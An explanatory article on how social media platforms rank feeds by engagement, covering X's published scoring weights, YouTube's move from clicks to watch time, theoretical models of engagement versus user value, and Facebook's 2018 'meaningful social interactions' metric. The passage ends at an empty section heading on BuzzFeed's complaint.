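# Ranking social media feeds by engagement: how it works and what harms have been documented

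## How a feed turns likes, replies and viewing time into a ranking

A social media feed is the list of posts or videos that people see when they open an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube or X (Twitter until July 2023). The simplest way to order a feed is by time, newest first. Most large platforms instead use a recommender system, which is software that chooses and orders the items for each user. They tune it mainly for engagement, which means the likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time that the platform records. This is called engagement-based ranking, and it places a post high in someone's feed when the software predicts that that person will react to it. Two people who follow the same accounts can therefore see quite different posts.

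Researchers, former employees and regulators have blamed this method for many problems, including clickbait, political hostility, spam, harmful video and compulsive use by teenagers. The evidence is uneven. Some comes from randomized experiments on real users' feeds, but some shows little more than that a problem occurs on a platform that ranks by engagement.

Platforms also differ in which actions they predict. *Feed Ranking and Social Harms*, Shiffman's presentation for the Integrity Institute, an association of tech workers, collected what press reports and company statements had disclosed by 2021. TikTok predicted whether a user would play a video, like it, comment on it or watch for an extended time. Facebook predicted likes, other reactions, comments and reshares, and YouTube used clicks, watch time and survey answers.

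### From thousands of posts to a few dozen

Ranking starts with a pool of candidate posts. The blog post *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* quotes a 2023 account by Twitter's engineers, who called this stage "candidate sourcing" and put ranking and filtering after it. This outline has lasted through several rewrites. According to X's May 2026 description of its "For You" feed, the candidates are recent posts by accounts the user follows and posts from the rest of the platform that a retrieval model picks out. The model turns each user and each post into a list of numbers and fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026, puts the pool at a few thousand posts, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 are shown.

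A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to take various actions on each candidate post. Older systems gave the model "features", facts that engineers chose to compute, such as whether the user has liked this author before or whether similar users liked the post. X dropped these in January 2026. Its ranking model is now a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and it works from the user's history of likes, replies and shares, PPC Land reported. By JOPR's count, the model makes about sixty predictions per post, including the chance that the user will copy the link, follow or mute the author, or report the post, and how many seconds the user will spend looking at it.

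After the system combines the predictions into a score, it adjusts the score by rules unrelated to the individual post. In X's August 2026 code, an author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%, so that one prolific account cannot fill the feed. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. A separate rule can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place, which gives newcomers some chance of an audience.

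Filters remove posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts that seem to break the platform's rules. X applies many of these checks after ranking. According to JOPR, 50 posts are selected for 35 places because the filters may drop some. Following an author switches off 26 of the checks, so a post can reach the author's followers but no one else.

The platform trains its next model on how users react to posts, including when they scroll past. The current model's predictions decide what people see, and people can react only to what they see, so those predictions also shape the data used to train the next model. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who analysed Twitter's 2023 code for the Knight First Amendment Institute, considers the training data much more important than the code. He writes that two models with different code and the same data will generally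 behave more alike than two with the same code and different data. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a commentary from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, draws the political conclusion that a model trained on past reactions can learn that anger holds attention without a programmer specifying this. This is an inference from the design, and a different kind of study is needed to measure whether it happens.

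### The score

The formula that joins the predictions is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The sum includes every action the model predicts. The model's probabilities differ for every user and post. The company chooses the weights, which are the same for everyone.

Twitter published its weights in spring 2023, which made it, according to Narayanan, the first major platform to disclose its engagement formula. It kept the weights separate from the code because engineers change them so often, and it revised the published file once soon after the release. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets, probably based on the first version. In the revised list, a reply is worth 13.5. Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm* reproduces all ten revised weights. The table below shows them beside two imaginary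 posts: a friend's holiday photo, which the user may well like, and a provocative opinion, which the user is less likely to like but more likely to answer. The probabilities are invented, and the dashes mark actions left out to keep the sum short.

| What the user might do | Weight | Photo: chance | Photo: points | Opinion: chance | Opinion: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
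| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 4% | 0.540 |
| Reply, and the author engages with the reply | 75 | 0.1% | 0.075 | 1% | 0.750 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post | 12 | – | – | – | – |
| Open the conversation and like or reply | 11 | – | – | – | – |
| Open the conversation and stay two minutes | 10 | – | – | – | – |
| Watch at least half of a video | 0.005 | – | – | – | – |
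| Ask to see less, mute or block | −74 | 0.05% | −0.037 | 0.5% | −0.370 |
| Report | −369 | 0% | 0 | 0.05% | −0.185 |
| **Score** | | | **0.22** | | **0.77** |

The opinion scores about three and a half times as high as the photo, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. Almost all of its lead comes from the two reply terms. If the chance that the user responds to the opinion by muting, blocking or asking to see less rises from 0.5% to 1.25%, the two posts tie, and above 1.25% the photo ranks higher. The formula therefore favours provocative posts only if they draw replies from users who probably won't take any of those steps. Measurement is needed to find out how many hostile posts do this.

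The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions. After the August 2026 release, a claim circulated that one report cancels 468 likes, because the new weight for a report is −234 and the weight for a like is 0.5. JOPR points out that the formula includes only the chance that this viewer will like or report a post, not the likes or reports it has already received. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny, and only a large weight gives it any influence on the order. The same is true of replies, to a lesser degree. Specialists make this mistake too. A researcher quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) described the 2023 system as adding up real likes and shares, which does not fit Narayanan's account of it.

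A post's reach also does not necessarily rise in proportion to its score. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, which many readers took to mean two to four times the reach. Narayanan warned that the real gain could be smaller or larger, because it depends on which other posts compete for places in the feed and how users respond.

### What X has published since 2023

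Elon Musk, X's owner, announced a new public version of the algorithm in January 2026 and promised monthly updates. The first release disappointed researchers because X withheld the weights "for security reasons", although it had included them in the 2023 release. The new release also left out the trained model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the code gave a pretence of transparency and that nobody could use it to audit the system.

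Later releases answered part of the complaint. In July X changed the code to favour posts from mutual followers, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*. On 13 August it added the working weights and the filtering code, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Slashdot quoted Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, as saying that outsiders could now run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. X also opened a settings page called "Under the Hood", where users with at least ten posts in the past month can download a file on how the ranking has treated their account (Pensler, *Auf GitHub*). In September X extended the page to tell users when local laws had reduced the visibility of their posts, according to Washenko (2026) in *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*.

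In the August weights, a like still counts 0.5, as it did in 2023, but a reply has fallen from 13.5 to 5, and copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like. Counting only likes and replies, the provocative opinion in the example would have scored 3.4 times as high as the photo under the 2023 weights, compared with 1.8 times under the 2026 weights. The July change partly counteracts this by raising the reply weight from 5 to 20 for an author's original posts when the user and author follow each other. It is unclear from the weights alone whether today's feed is calmer than the one of 2023, because the models that supply the probabilities have also changed.

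The other difference is viewing time. The 2023 list appeared to have no term for pausing on a post while scrolling, which Narayanan welcomed because people pause on things they would never choose to share. It did reward a two-minute stay, but only after a click. The August 2026 weights give 0.004 for each second of predicted viewing, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October Musk said that X was developing models to predict viewing time better and to identify posts that people read to the end. X had not explained how much weight these predictions would have relative to the existing signals, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

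X is unusual in publishing any details of how it ranks posts. What is known about other platforms' weights comes from leaks and occasional company statements. The same general scheme still describes those platforms fairly well. Facebook's 2018 points system and YouTube's earlier switch from clicks to watch time were both choices about what to predict and how much it should count.

### Why platforms rank by engagement

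Engagement data cost almost nothing to collect. Every session produces hundreds of signals within seconds, from people who would never fill in a questionnaire, and a company that changes its ranking in the morning can see a difference in clicks by the evening. Settings that let users state what they want produce far less data, because only 1 or 2% of users use them. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave that estimate in an interview for *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024).

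The larger reason for ranking by engagement is money. Most platforms depend on advertising, and they can show more ads to people who stay longer and come back more often. Ranking by engagement increases both. Randomized experiments at Twitter found that users spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the newest-first one, and Stray says engagement ranking is good for keeping users over the long term. He adds that this doesn't prove harm, since someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it.

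No large platform relies on engagement alone, and by Stray's estimate none has since about 2015. Companies also predict quality, for instance whether a post is clickbait or whether its source has authority. Leaked documents describe a 2019 experiment in which Facebook removed these quality predictions from some users' feeds. Those users ended up using Facebook less. However, the benefit of the quality predictions took about two years to appear, and in the short run they reduced engagement. Iyer sees this delay as one reason companies underuse them, because a team that must show results this quarter will struggle to defend a change that lowers engagement at first. Iyer also stresses that engagement terms still dominate the ranking.

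### Preferences, amplification and the comparison feed

Treating a click as a sign of what someone wants relies on what economists call revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour suggests they want. Stated preference is what people say they want when asked. The two often agree, but a user may read an entire quarrel and then wish the app had not shown it. When stated and revealed preferences differ, an engagement-based system follows the behaviour.

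Ranking amplifies a kind of post if the ranked feed contains more of it than some other feed would, so a claim of amplification needs to specify the other feed. Most studies use the reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, made this comparison for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all of the tweets in mixed order, without being told which feed each came from.

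This baseline is useful because it holds the user's choice of accounts constant. If the ranked feed is angrier, the reason cannot simply be that the user follows angry people. But ranking also influences whom people follow. Suppose that in 2021 Twitter's algorithm kept showing someone a furious commentator's posts until they followed him. By 2023 his posts appear in both feeds, so they count as the user's choice, and the comparison leaves out the earlier influence of ranking. A study of this kind can therefore find a small difference between the feeds even if ranking has had a large effect over the years.

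A newest-first feed is also not a neutral picture of what users want, because it gives the most space to whoever posts most often. Milli and colleagues note that users might prefer the more emotional posts from accounts they follow but have no way to ask for them. In that case, the ranking would be giving them what they want, not exploiting a bias. The researchers' survey therefore also asked about each tweet whether people wanted to see more like it.

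Researchers report such differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how far scores typically fall from their average. If posts score 50 out of 100 for anger on average, with an SD of 20, then a feed that averages 60 is 0.5 SD angrier. Using SDs makes it possible to compare results from different scales. Milli and colleagues found tweets in the ranked feed 0.47 SD angrier than those in the newest-first feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, which they do only roughly, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of tweets in the newest-first feed. With an effect of 0.1 SD, it would be angrier than only about 54%. The SD may describe the spread among posts or among people, so a shift of 0.47 SD in the tone of tweets doesn't by itself show how far anyone's opinions move. Effects on opinions are usually much smaller.

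### Kinds of evidence

Much of what outsiders know about Facebook comes from internal documents, especially those that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. Lawsuits have since brought out more documents from several companies. These documents are the best source on what staff measured, what they proposed and what executives turned down. But they are incomplete, and a leaker or lawyer selected them for a purpose. A slide may include a striking percentage but not the method behind it, and an employee's worry in a memo doesn't show that the worry was justified. Stray and Iyer tested some of the leaked material against wider experience. They held an off-the-record workshop with people from a range of platforms, then listed the public evidence for about twenty claims on which the group agreed.

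The documents are most convincing when they report company experiments, often called A/B tests. In these, a platform gives a random share of its users a different feed and compares them with the rest. Because the groups are random, a difference between them comes from the feed, and samples in the millions make even tiny effects detectable. But the company decides when to stop the test and what to measure, which is usually use of the product. Had Facebook's 2019 experiment ended after a month, it would have missed the eventual result.

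An algorithmic audit examines the ranking from outside, without access to the code. In the study by Milli and colleagues, for example, a browser extension recorded each participant's ranked feed while hiding it from view. Audits of real accounts show which posts the ranking selects for actual people, but not how months of such a feed affect them. The participants are also volunteers, in this study paid online workers who used Chrome and followed at least fifty accounts. Audits also depend on what the platform allows. The researchers got their newest-first tweets through Twitter's data interface for outside developers, and Narayanan wrote that within months of the study the company had essentially shut down research through it.

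When researchers and journalists can't get real users' data, they set up test accounts. They register as, say, a thirteen-year-old, follow a script such as pausing on every video about dieting, and record what the platform recommends next. A single account is enough to prove that a platform will serve certain material to a user it believes to be a child, and to measure how quickly it does so. Researchers can't use these results to estimate how many children see that material, because few children behave the way the script prescribes.

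Field experiments most directly test how ranking affects users, which is the question most people care about. Researchers recruit real users, randomly change the feeds of some of them for several weeks, and then compare the groups' behaviour, mood or opinions. Random assignment lets them provide stronger causal evidence than an audit can. But a few weeks is short compared with a decade of use, and the experiments change only the participants' feeds. Their friends, newspapers and politicians still write for an audience selected by an engagement-based system, so that system still influences the posts in the altered feeds. If ranking does its main damage by changing what people write, an experiment on readers can find no effect even though the damage exists.

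## Why engagement is a poor measure of what users value

Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preference, which means inferring what users value from what they do. A user who watches videos until two in the morning and regrets it therefore scores higher than one who watches a good documentary and goes to bed early.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of how engagement can mislead a platform about what users value. The platform in their model aims only to make its users happy, not to make a profit, but it can observe only what they do. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone takes the bowl away.

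### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers. The impulsive self reacts to the post on the screen, and if the post appeals to it, the user continues to the next one without thinking. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, based partly on how visits usually turn out. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

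The model needs four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self, while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user could be doing instead, per post.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self. The researchers call this "moreishness", after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

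On average the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) posts. After that the user gets nothing more from the feed, but stays as long as each post hooks the impulsive self, which adds p/(1 − p) posts on average. This gives two formulas:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero. Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, so the user wants ten posts and gains half a point from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes the feed more moreish, and what happens if it instead raises q to about 0.93 by finding more posts that the user wants to see.

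| Feed | p | Posts wanted | Unwanted extra posts | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| More posts worth seeing | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

The very moreish feed and the feed with more posts worth seeing both produce sessions of 14 posts. The user gets seven times as much value from the second feed, but the platform cannot tell them apart by session length. If the platform keeps raising p, sessions get longer until p reaches about 0.83, when they last 15 posts and the user gains nothing from a visit. Slightly beyond that point, the user goes "cold turkey" and leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user zero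 net value.

Moreish posts, the ones that hook people, are often better posts too, in which case engagement and value rise together up to a point and then diverge. Engagement is close to a perfect guide if no post is very moreish and all posts are worth about the same. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging feed can differ from the most valuable one for only two reasons. Either it is more moreish, or it holds the user's interest for longer with less valuable posts, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough.

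The model is theoretical and includes no measurements of real users. Its most debatable step is to judge users' welfare by what they prefer on reflection. People may believe they ought to prefer lectures and still get real pleasure from videos they say they don't value. The model also fits badly with someone who opens an app from habit, because it treats every visit as a considered choice. Neither objection undermines its main point that longer sessions alone are not evidence that users are better off.

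### When the proxy and the target separate

Engagement is a proxy for value to users, which the platform can't measure directly. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. In a feed, part of this effect is simple arithmetic. Suppose a post's engagement is the sum of its value and its lure (a misleading headline, say), and that the two vary independently, by equal amounts and along a bell curve. Among posts with exceptionally high engagement, on average half of the excess comes from lure. Ranking by engagement would still raise value in this case, but by less than it raises engagement. Value would fall only if lure came at its expense.

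Much of the public evidence on how engagement relates to what users value is in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the paper that came out of Stray and Iyer's workshop. Many participants had found negative correlations between engagement and various measures of quality, which they thought were large but not present everywhere. A 2020 Facebook analysis used surveys that asked whether posts were good or bad for the world. The 1 or 2% of posts with the widest reach were rated "good" less often than average and "bad" more often. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them.

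YouTube disputes this. Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of its recommendations in 2011, wrote in the 2021 post *On YouTube's recommendation system* that the company had no evidence that such "borderline" videos were more engaging on average. He added that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than videos that say the earth is round. That comparison is weak because YouTube had been demoting borderline videos for two years by then.

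The evidence on the other side has a similar flaw. Ranked feeds show poor posts mainly when their predicted engagement is high, but they can show good posts with lower predicted engagement. Low quality and high engagement will therefore tend to go together among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated across all the posts available. Cunningham and colleagues warn that data from ranked feeds can mislead for this reason, although the participants felt they had enough other evidence to believe the relationship was real.

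Surveys allow a more direct comparison between behaviour and what people say. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) tested the company's earlier rules of thumb for guessing users' interests. When those rules marked a video as a match, the user agreed only 48.3% of the time. However, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that people on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with those they called unsatisfying. Engagement therefore broadly agrees with reported satisfaction, but it is misleading for the videos where the two differ.

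### YouTube: clicks, then watch time, then stars

In 2011 YouTube chose recommendations to get as many clicks as possible. Goodrow described the result in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. A user searches for footage of a recent fight and clicks on a picture of a punch, but the video shows a man in his living room talking about the fight, so the user keeps trying other videos. YouTube counted a view for each disappointing video, so bad recommendations could score higher than good ones.

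On 15 March 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people kept watching. Views fell by about 20% in a day, but just as many people visited the site, and they watched for longer. Some makers of misleading videos called to complain. In October YouTube extended the change to its search results.

Watch time was a good answer to fake thumbnails, because a viewer who feels cheated usually leaves. But YouTube was still inferring happiness from behaviour. It explained in 2012 that viewers watching more "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found", and said that longer viewing would also bring in more revenue. The software counted the time a recommendation added to the whole visit, including later videos, so it would have counted the unwanted extra posts in Kleinberg and colleagues' model as a success. YouTube later set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day. In *You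 know what's cool?*, Goodrow (2017) celebrated reaching it.

To see where YouTube's recommendations led, researchers at the Pew Research Center (2018) started from videos on popular English-language channels and followed four recommendations in a row, picking each at random from five. After 174,117 of these walks, they concluded that the system steered people towards progressively longer and more popular videos, which is roughly what one would expect from software that rewards viewing time. The study doesn't show that the longer videos were worse, or that real viewers took those paths.

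The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that critics inside and outside YouTube said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. Goodrow described a milder problem, writing that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. In 2016 YouTube changed its recommendations to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged partly by surveys. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. A model trained on these answers predicts the ratings everyone else would have given.

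This deals with the late-night viewer only if the viewer answers honestly and the prediction is right, and neither is easy to ensure. Kuaishou attaches its questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views and gets an answer less than 2% of the time, which makes fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. It also asks only people who have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it gets no answers about videos that people skip at once. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' real answers, which means they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. People also rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale, so YouTube once tried a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

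Even perfect surveys would not solve every problem. As Goodrow noted, a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the earth is flat. YouTube therefore has people rate how authoritative news and information videos are, and trains software to copy their judgments. Authoritativeness is different from user satisfaction, and YouTube lets it overrule the other signals for these videos.

Today YouTube lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its recommendation system's two goals, but outsiders can't check how much weight it gets relative to viewing time. The Mozilla Foundation has argued that engagement still comes first. In February 2026, Goodrow told jurors in a lawsuit over compulsive use that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" and that it regards endless scrolling as a failure, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026).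 The plaintiff's lawyer responded with company documents in which engagement was a priority. The testimony and the documents could both be accurate if YouTube uses several measures.

### Facebook and bait

Facebook had the same difficulty with links to articles. In August 2014 it announced that it would consider how long people spent away from Facebook after clicking a link, because a reader who comes straight back has probably found little worth reading. This resembled YouTube's change from clicks to watch time. Two years later Facebook added software to recognize headlines that exaggerate or withhold the main fact.

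Unlike clickbait, engagement bait needn't deceive anyone. It asks for the action that the ranking rewards, for instance by telling readers to like a post if they love their mother or to tag a friend who is always late. In December 2017 Facebook announced that it would show such posts to fewer people. The posts also counted towards meaningful social interactions (MSI), the points-based metric that Facebook adopted in 2018 as a measure of its own success. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a leaked document with a plan to stop counting engagement bait, bullying and excessive comments towards MSI. A metric that only counts comments can't distinguish cruel ones from kind ones.

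These measures reduced particular kinds of bait, but publishers who want reach still have an incentive to look for other ways to earn engagement that the measures don't yet cover.

### What happened when Facebook turned ranking off

Although engagement is a poor measure of what users value, Facebook's own tests suggest that people don't prefer a feed that ignores it. Kantrowitz (2021), in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, reported from documents Haugen leaked that a Facebook researcher turned off nearly all ranking for 0.05% of users in February 2018. Those users hid 50% more posts. They saw more from Facebook Groups and twice as much from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. MSI fell by 20%, and visits were declining when the researcher wrote the report. Measures of harmful posts "shot through the roof", even though the researcher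 had kept a first layer of the software that screens for them.

The result matched what Facebook already believed. In 2021, The Washington Post reported on an internal document from 2014 that summarized earlier tests, in which users who could turn ranking off spent less time in the feed, posted less and eventually logged in less often.

In the 2018 test, Facebook unexpectedly made more money from the unranked feed, because people scrolled further in search of something interesting and passed more ads. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* cites this as evidence against the idea that Facebook ranks posts purely for profit, but concedes that annoyed users might eventually leave, and Facebook would then lose the revenue. The result also suggests that viewing time is an unreliable measure of what users value, since these users scrolled more when the feed was worse.

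People also used ranked feeds more in other companies' tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter comparison in which users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. In 2020 experiments, chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Several platforms said that such losses lasted for months or years, which makes it unlikely that people just needed time to adjust.

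This is strong evidence that ranking is better than no ranking for most users, or at least that they return to it more. It is weaker evidence for ranking by engagement, because the ordinary feeds in these comparisons also contained many adjustments for quality. The 2018 test removed some of those along with the engagement predictions, so nobody in it saw a feed that dropped engagement but kept the quality adjustments. The researcher noted that Facebook normally cut the reach of posts from unfollowed pages "massively" because users complained about them.

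In an internal presentation dated 6 May 2018 and titled "Is Ranking Good?", a Facebook employee answered "Probably", and remarked that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous at Facebook". The employee described the evidence in favour as "extensive, and nearly universal", since use dropped as soon as anyone disabled ranking. But the employee thought that ranking had changed what it meant to add a friend. When software hides dull posts, people can add dull friends without having to see what they post, so they accept almost anyone. A friend request then no longer means "I care about you" but "I might conceivably care about something you share someday". The employee argued that this discourages personal posts and lets bad ones spread further through longer friend lists. Cameron and colleagues report that other employees disagreed in the comments.

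If the employee was right, an unranked feed could work better than it did in the tests. People had built their friend lists over years in which ranking limited how much each added friend affected their feeds, and the researchers then removed ranking overnight. A user who had always had a chronological feed might have far fewer friends on Facebook and like the feed better. But this is conjecture, and the measured results all favour ranking.

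### Quality often costs engagement before it pays

It is more practical to compare feeds that give quality more weight with feeds that give it less. Cunningham and colleagues found three public cases in which a company tracked the effect long enough to see it reverse.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to clicks (2012) | Fewer clicks | More users keep coming back |
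| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook removes quality terms for some users | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Less activity after two years |

The Facebook case is the 2019 experiment that Iyer used to explain why companies neglect quality. The most important quality terms were those against clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertising. For YouTube's tabloid videos, Goodrow's 2021 post mentions only the eventual gain of 0.5% over two and a half months.

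Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after an experiment of one or two weeks, which is too short to show such a reversal. Kleinberg and colleagues' model can explain the delay. Bait lengthens visits immediately, but the user's reflective self needs many visits to learn that the app has become a waste of time.

The effects are small, and three cases that companies or leakers made public are not a random sample. Still, most workshop participants believed that many kinds of quality measure raise retention, meaning that more users keep coming back. Several platforms also said that predicted survey answers could raise retention, although Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this in 2024. Meta has since reported that a survey-trained model raised retention in a test on more than ten million users.

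Retention probably reflects what users value better than viewing time does, because coming back is more of a decision than not leaving. But it is still a measure of behaviour, and companies profit when users return. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared survey questions across 18 countries. They asked some users whether a video had been worth their time and others how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers about returning better predicted whether people came back the next day. A company that chooses its survey question by how well it predicts retention will therefore ask users whether they expect to return, even though asking whether a video was worth their time is closer to what they care about on reflection.

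## Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed to promote posts that would lead friends and relatives to respond to each other. The company had come to think that rewarding viewing time filled the feed with videos that people watched passively. Under the new measure, called meaningful social interactions (MSI), Facebook gave posts points for likes, comments, reactions and reshares.

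Outsiders know more about this change than about any other revision of an engagement formula, because Facebook's staff argued about its effects in writing for years and Haugen copied the documents. Her collection, known as the Facebook Papers, holds more than 1,300 documents, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues. The public can read only some of them. Gizmodo published a selection with names blacked out and withheld two notes from a series on how MSI worked, Cameron and colleagues explain. A Harvard archive with more than 800 documents opened in October 2023, according to The Journalist's Resource.

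The papers also vary in authority. A former employee said in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that most are posts and comment threads from Facebook's internal network, where anyone could write about anything. Because the names were removed, readers often can't tell whether a remark came from the person who ran the analysis or from someone commenting to put off other work.

### Falling interaction and the first weights

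Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less as 2017 went on, and they had been writing fewer personal posts for years. Staff feared that people would eventually leave, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, an article by Hagey and Horwitz from The Wall Street Journal's 2021 investigation. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams that studied the decline "never really figured out why metrics declined", but they suspected that video and other professional material was part of the cause.

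Zuckerberg gave the public a different reason. He cited research that watching videos passively was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he told users to expect to spend less time on Facebook. The company had already accepted a similar loss in the last quarter of 2017, when it showed fewer videos and time on the site fell by 50 million hours a day, Inverse reported. The public and private reasons are compatible. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

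Facebook staff had little more than a month to decide how many likes a comment should count for. According to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the leaked papers, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. Respondents cared more about who responded to them than about how. Many placed little value on having a post reshared, which they saw as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Staff also used earlier experiments that had given some posts a few extra likes or comments to estimate how many new posts each kind of feedback would encourage people to write.

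For the first half of 2018 they settled on these points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (love, haha, wow, sad, angry), or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Hagey and Horwitz's weights match Metz's except for events, where they report 5 points for replying to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP.

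Suppose a photo of a new baby gets 100 likes from friends, which are worth 100 points at full value. A post about immigration gets only 10 likes, but also 10 angry reactions and 10 long comments, for a total of 10 + 50 + 300 = 360 points. The comments supply most of those points, whether they are kind or cruel. If all the responses to the immigration post came from strangers, its total would fall to 108, which is still higher than the photo's.

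The weights did not account for tone because of how staff chose them. Staff had asked people about kinds of feedback and estimated which kinds would keep authors posting. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note describing the survey mentioned no questions about the content of posts or comments. The formula therefore did not directly include what readers thought of any argument that followed a post.

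Facebook arranged the feed to produce as many of these points as possible, using predictions as Twitter did. The company told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because the earlier ranking had also considered likes, comments and shares. It also said it had tested three versions on some users before launch. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, thought a change of this size needed "thousands of different ways of testing it". He also doubted that one definition of meaningful interaction could suit every country. In Myanmar, for instance, people used Facebook more as a news service than to keep up with friends.

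### More interaction and worse reviews

The change worked by the company's main measures. A research note of 6 November 2019 called MSI "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018, including interactions, daily users and revenue. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments. Metz reports that people spent longer looking at their feeds, whereas Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Both could be right, since the feed is only one part of Facebook.

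The gains were uneven and did not last. By April 2018 MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook had chosen 11 countries where it would mix MSI with more recommended video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

Data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. One memo did report as a benefit that people found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, and that posts from close connections were also more trustworthy. Facebook's researchers traced the problems users reported to the large rewards for comments and reshares, which also applied to posts from publishers and politicians.

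### BuzzFeed's complaint and the November 2018 memo

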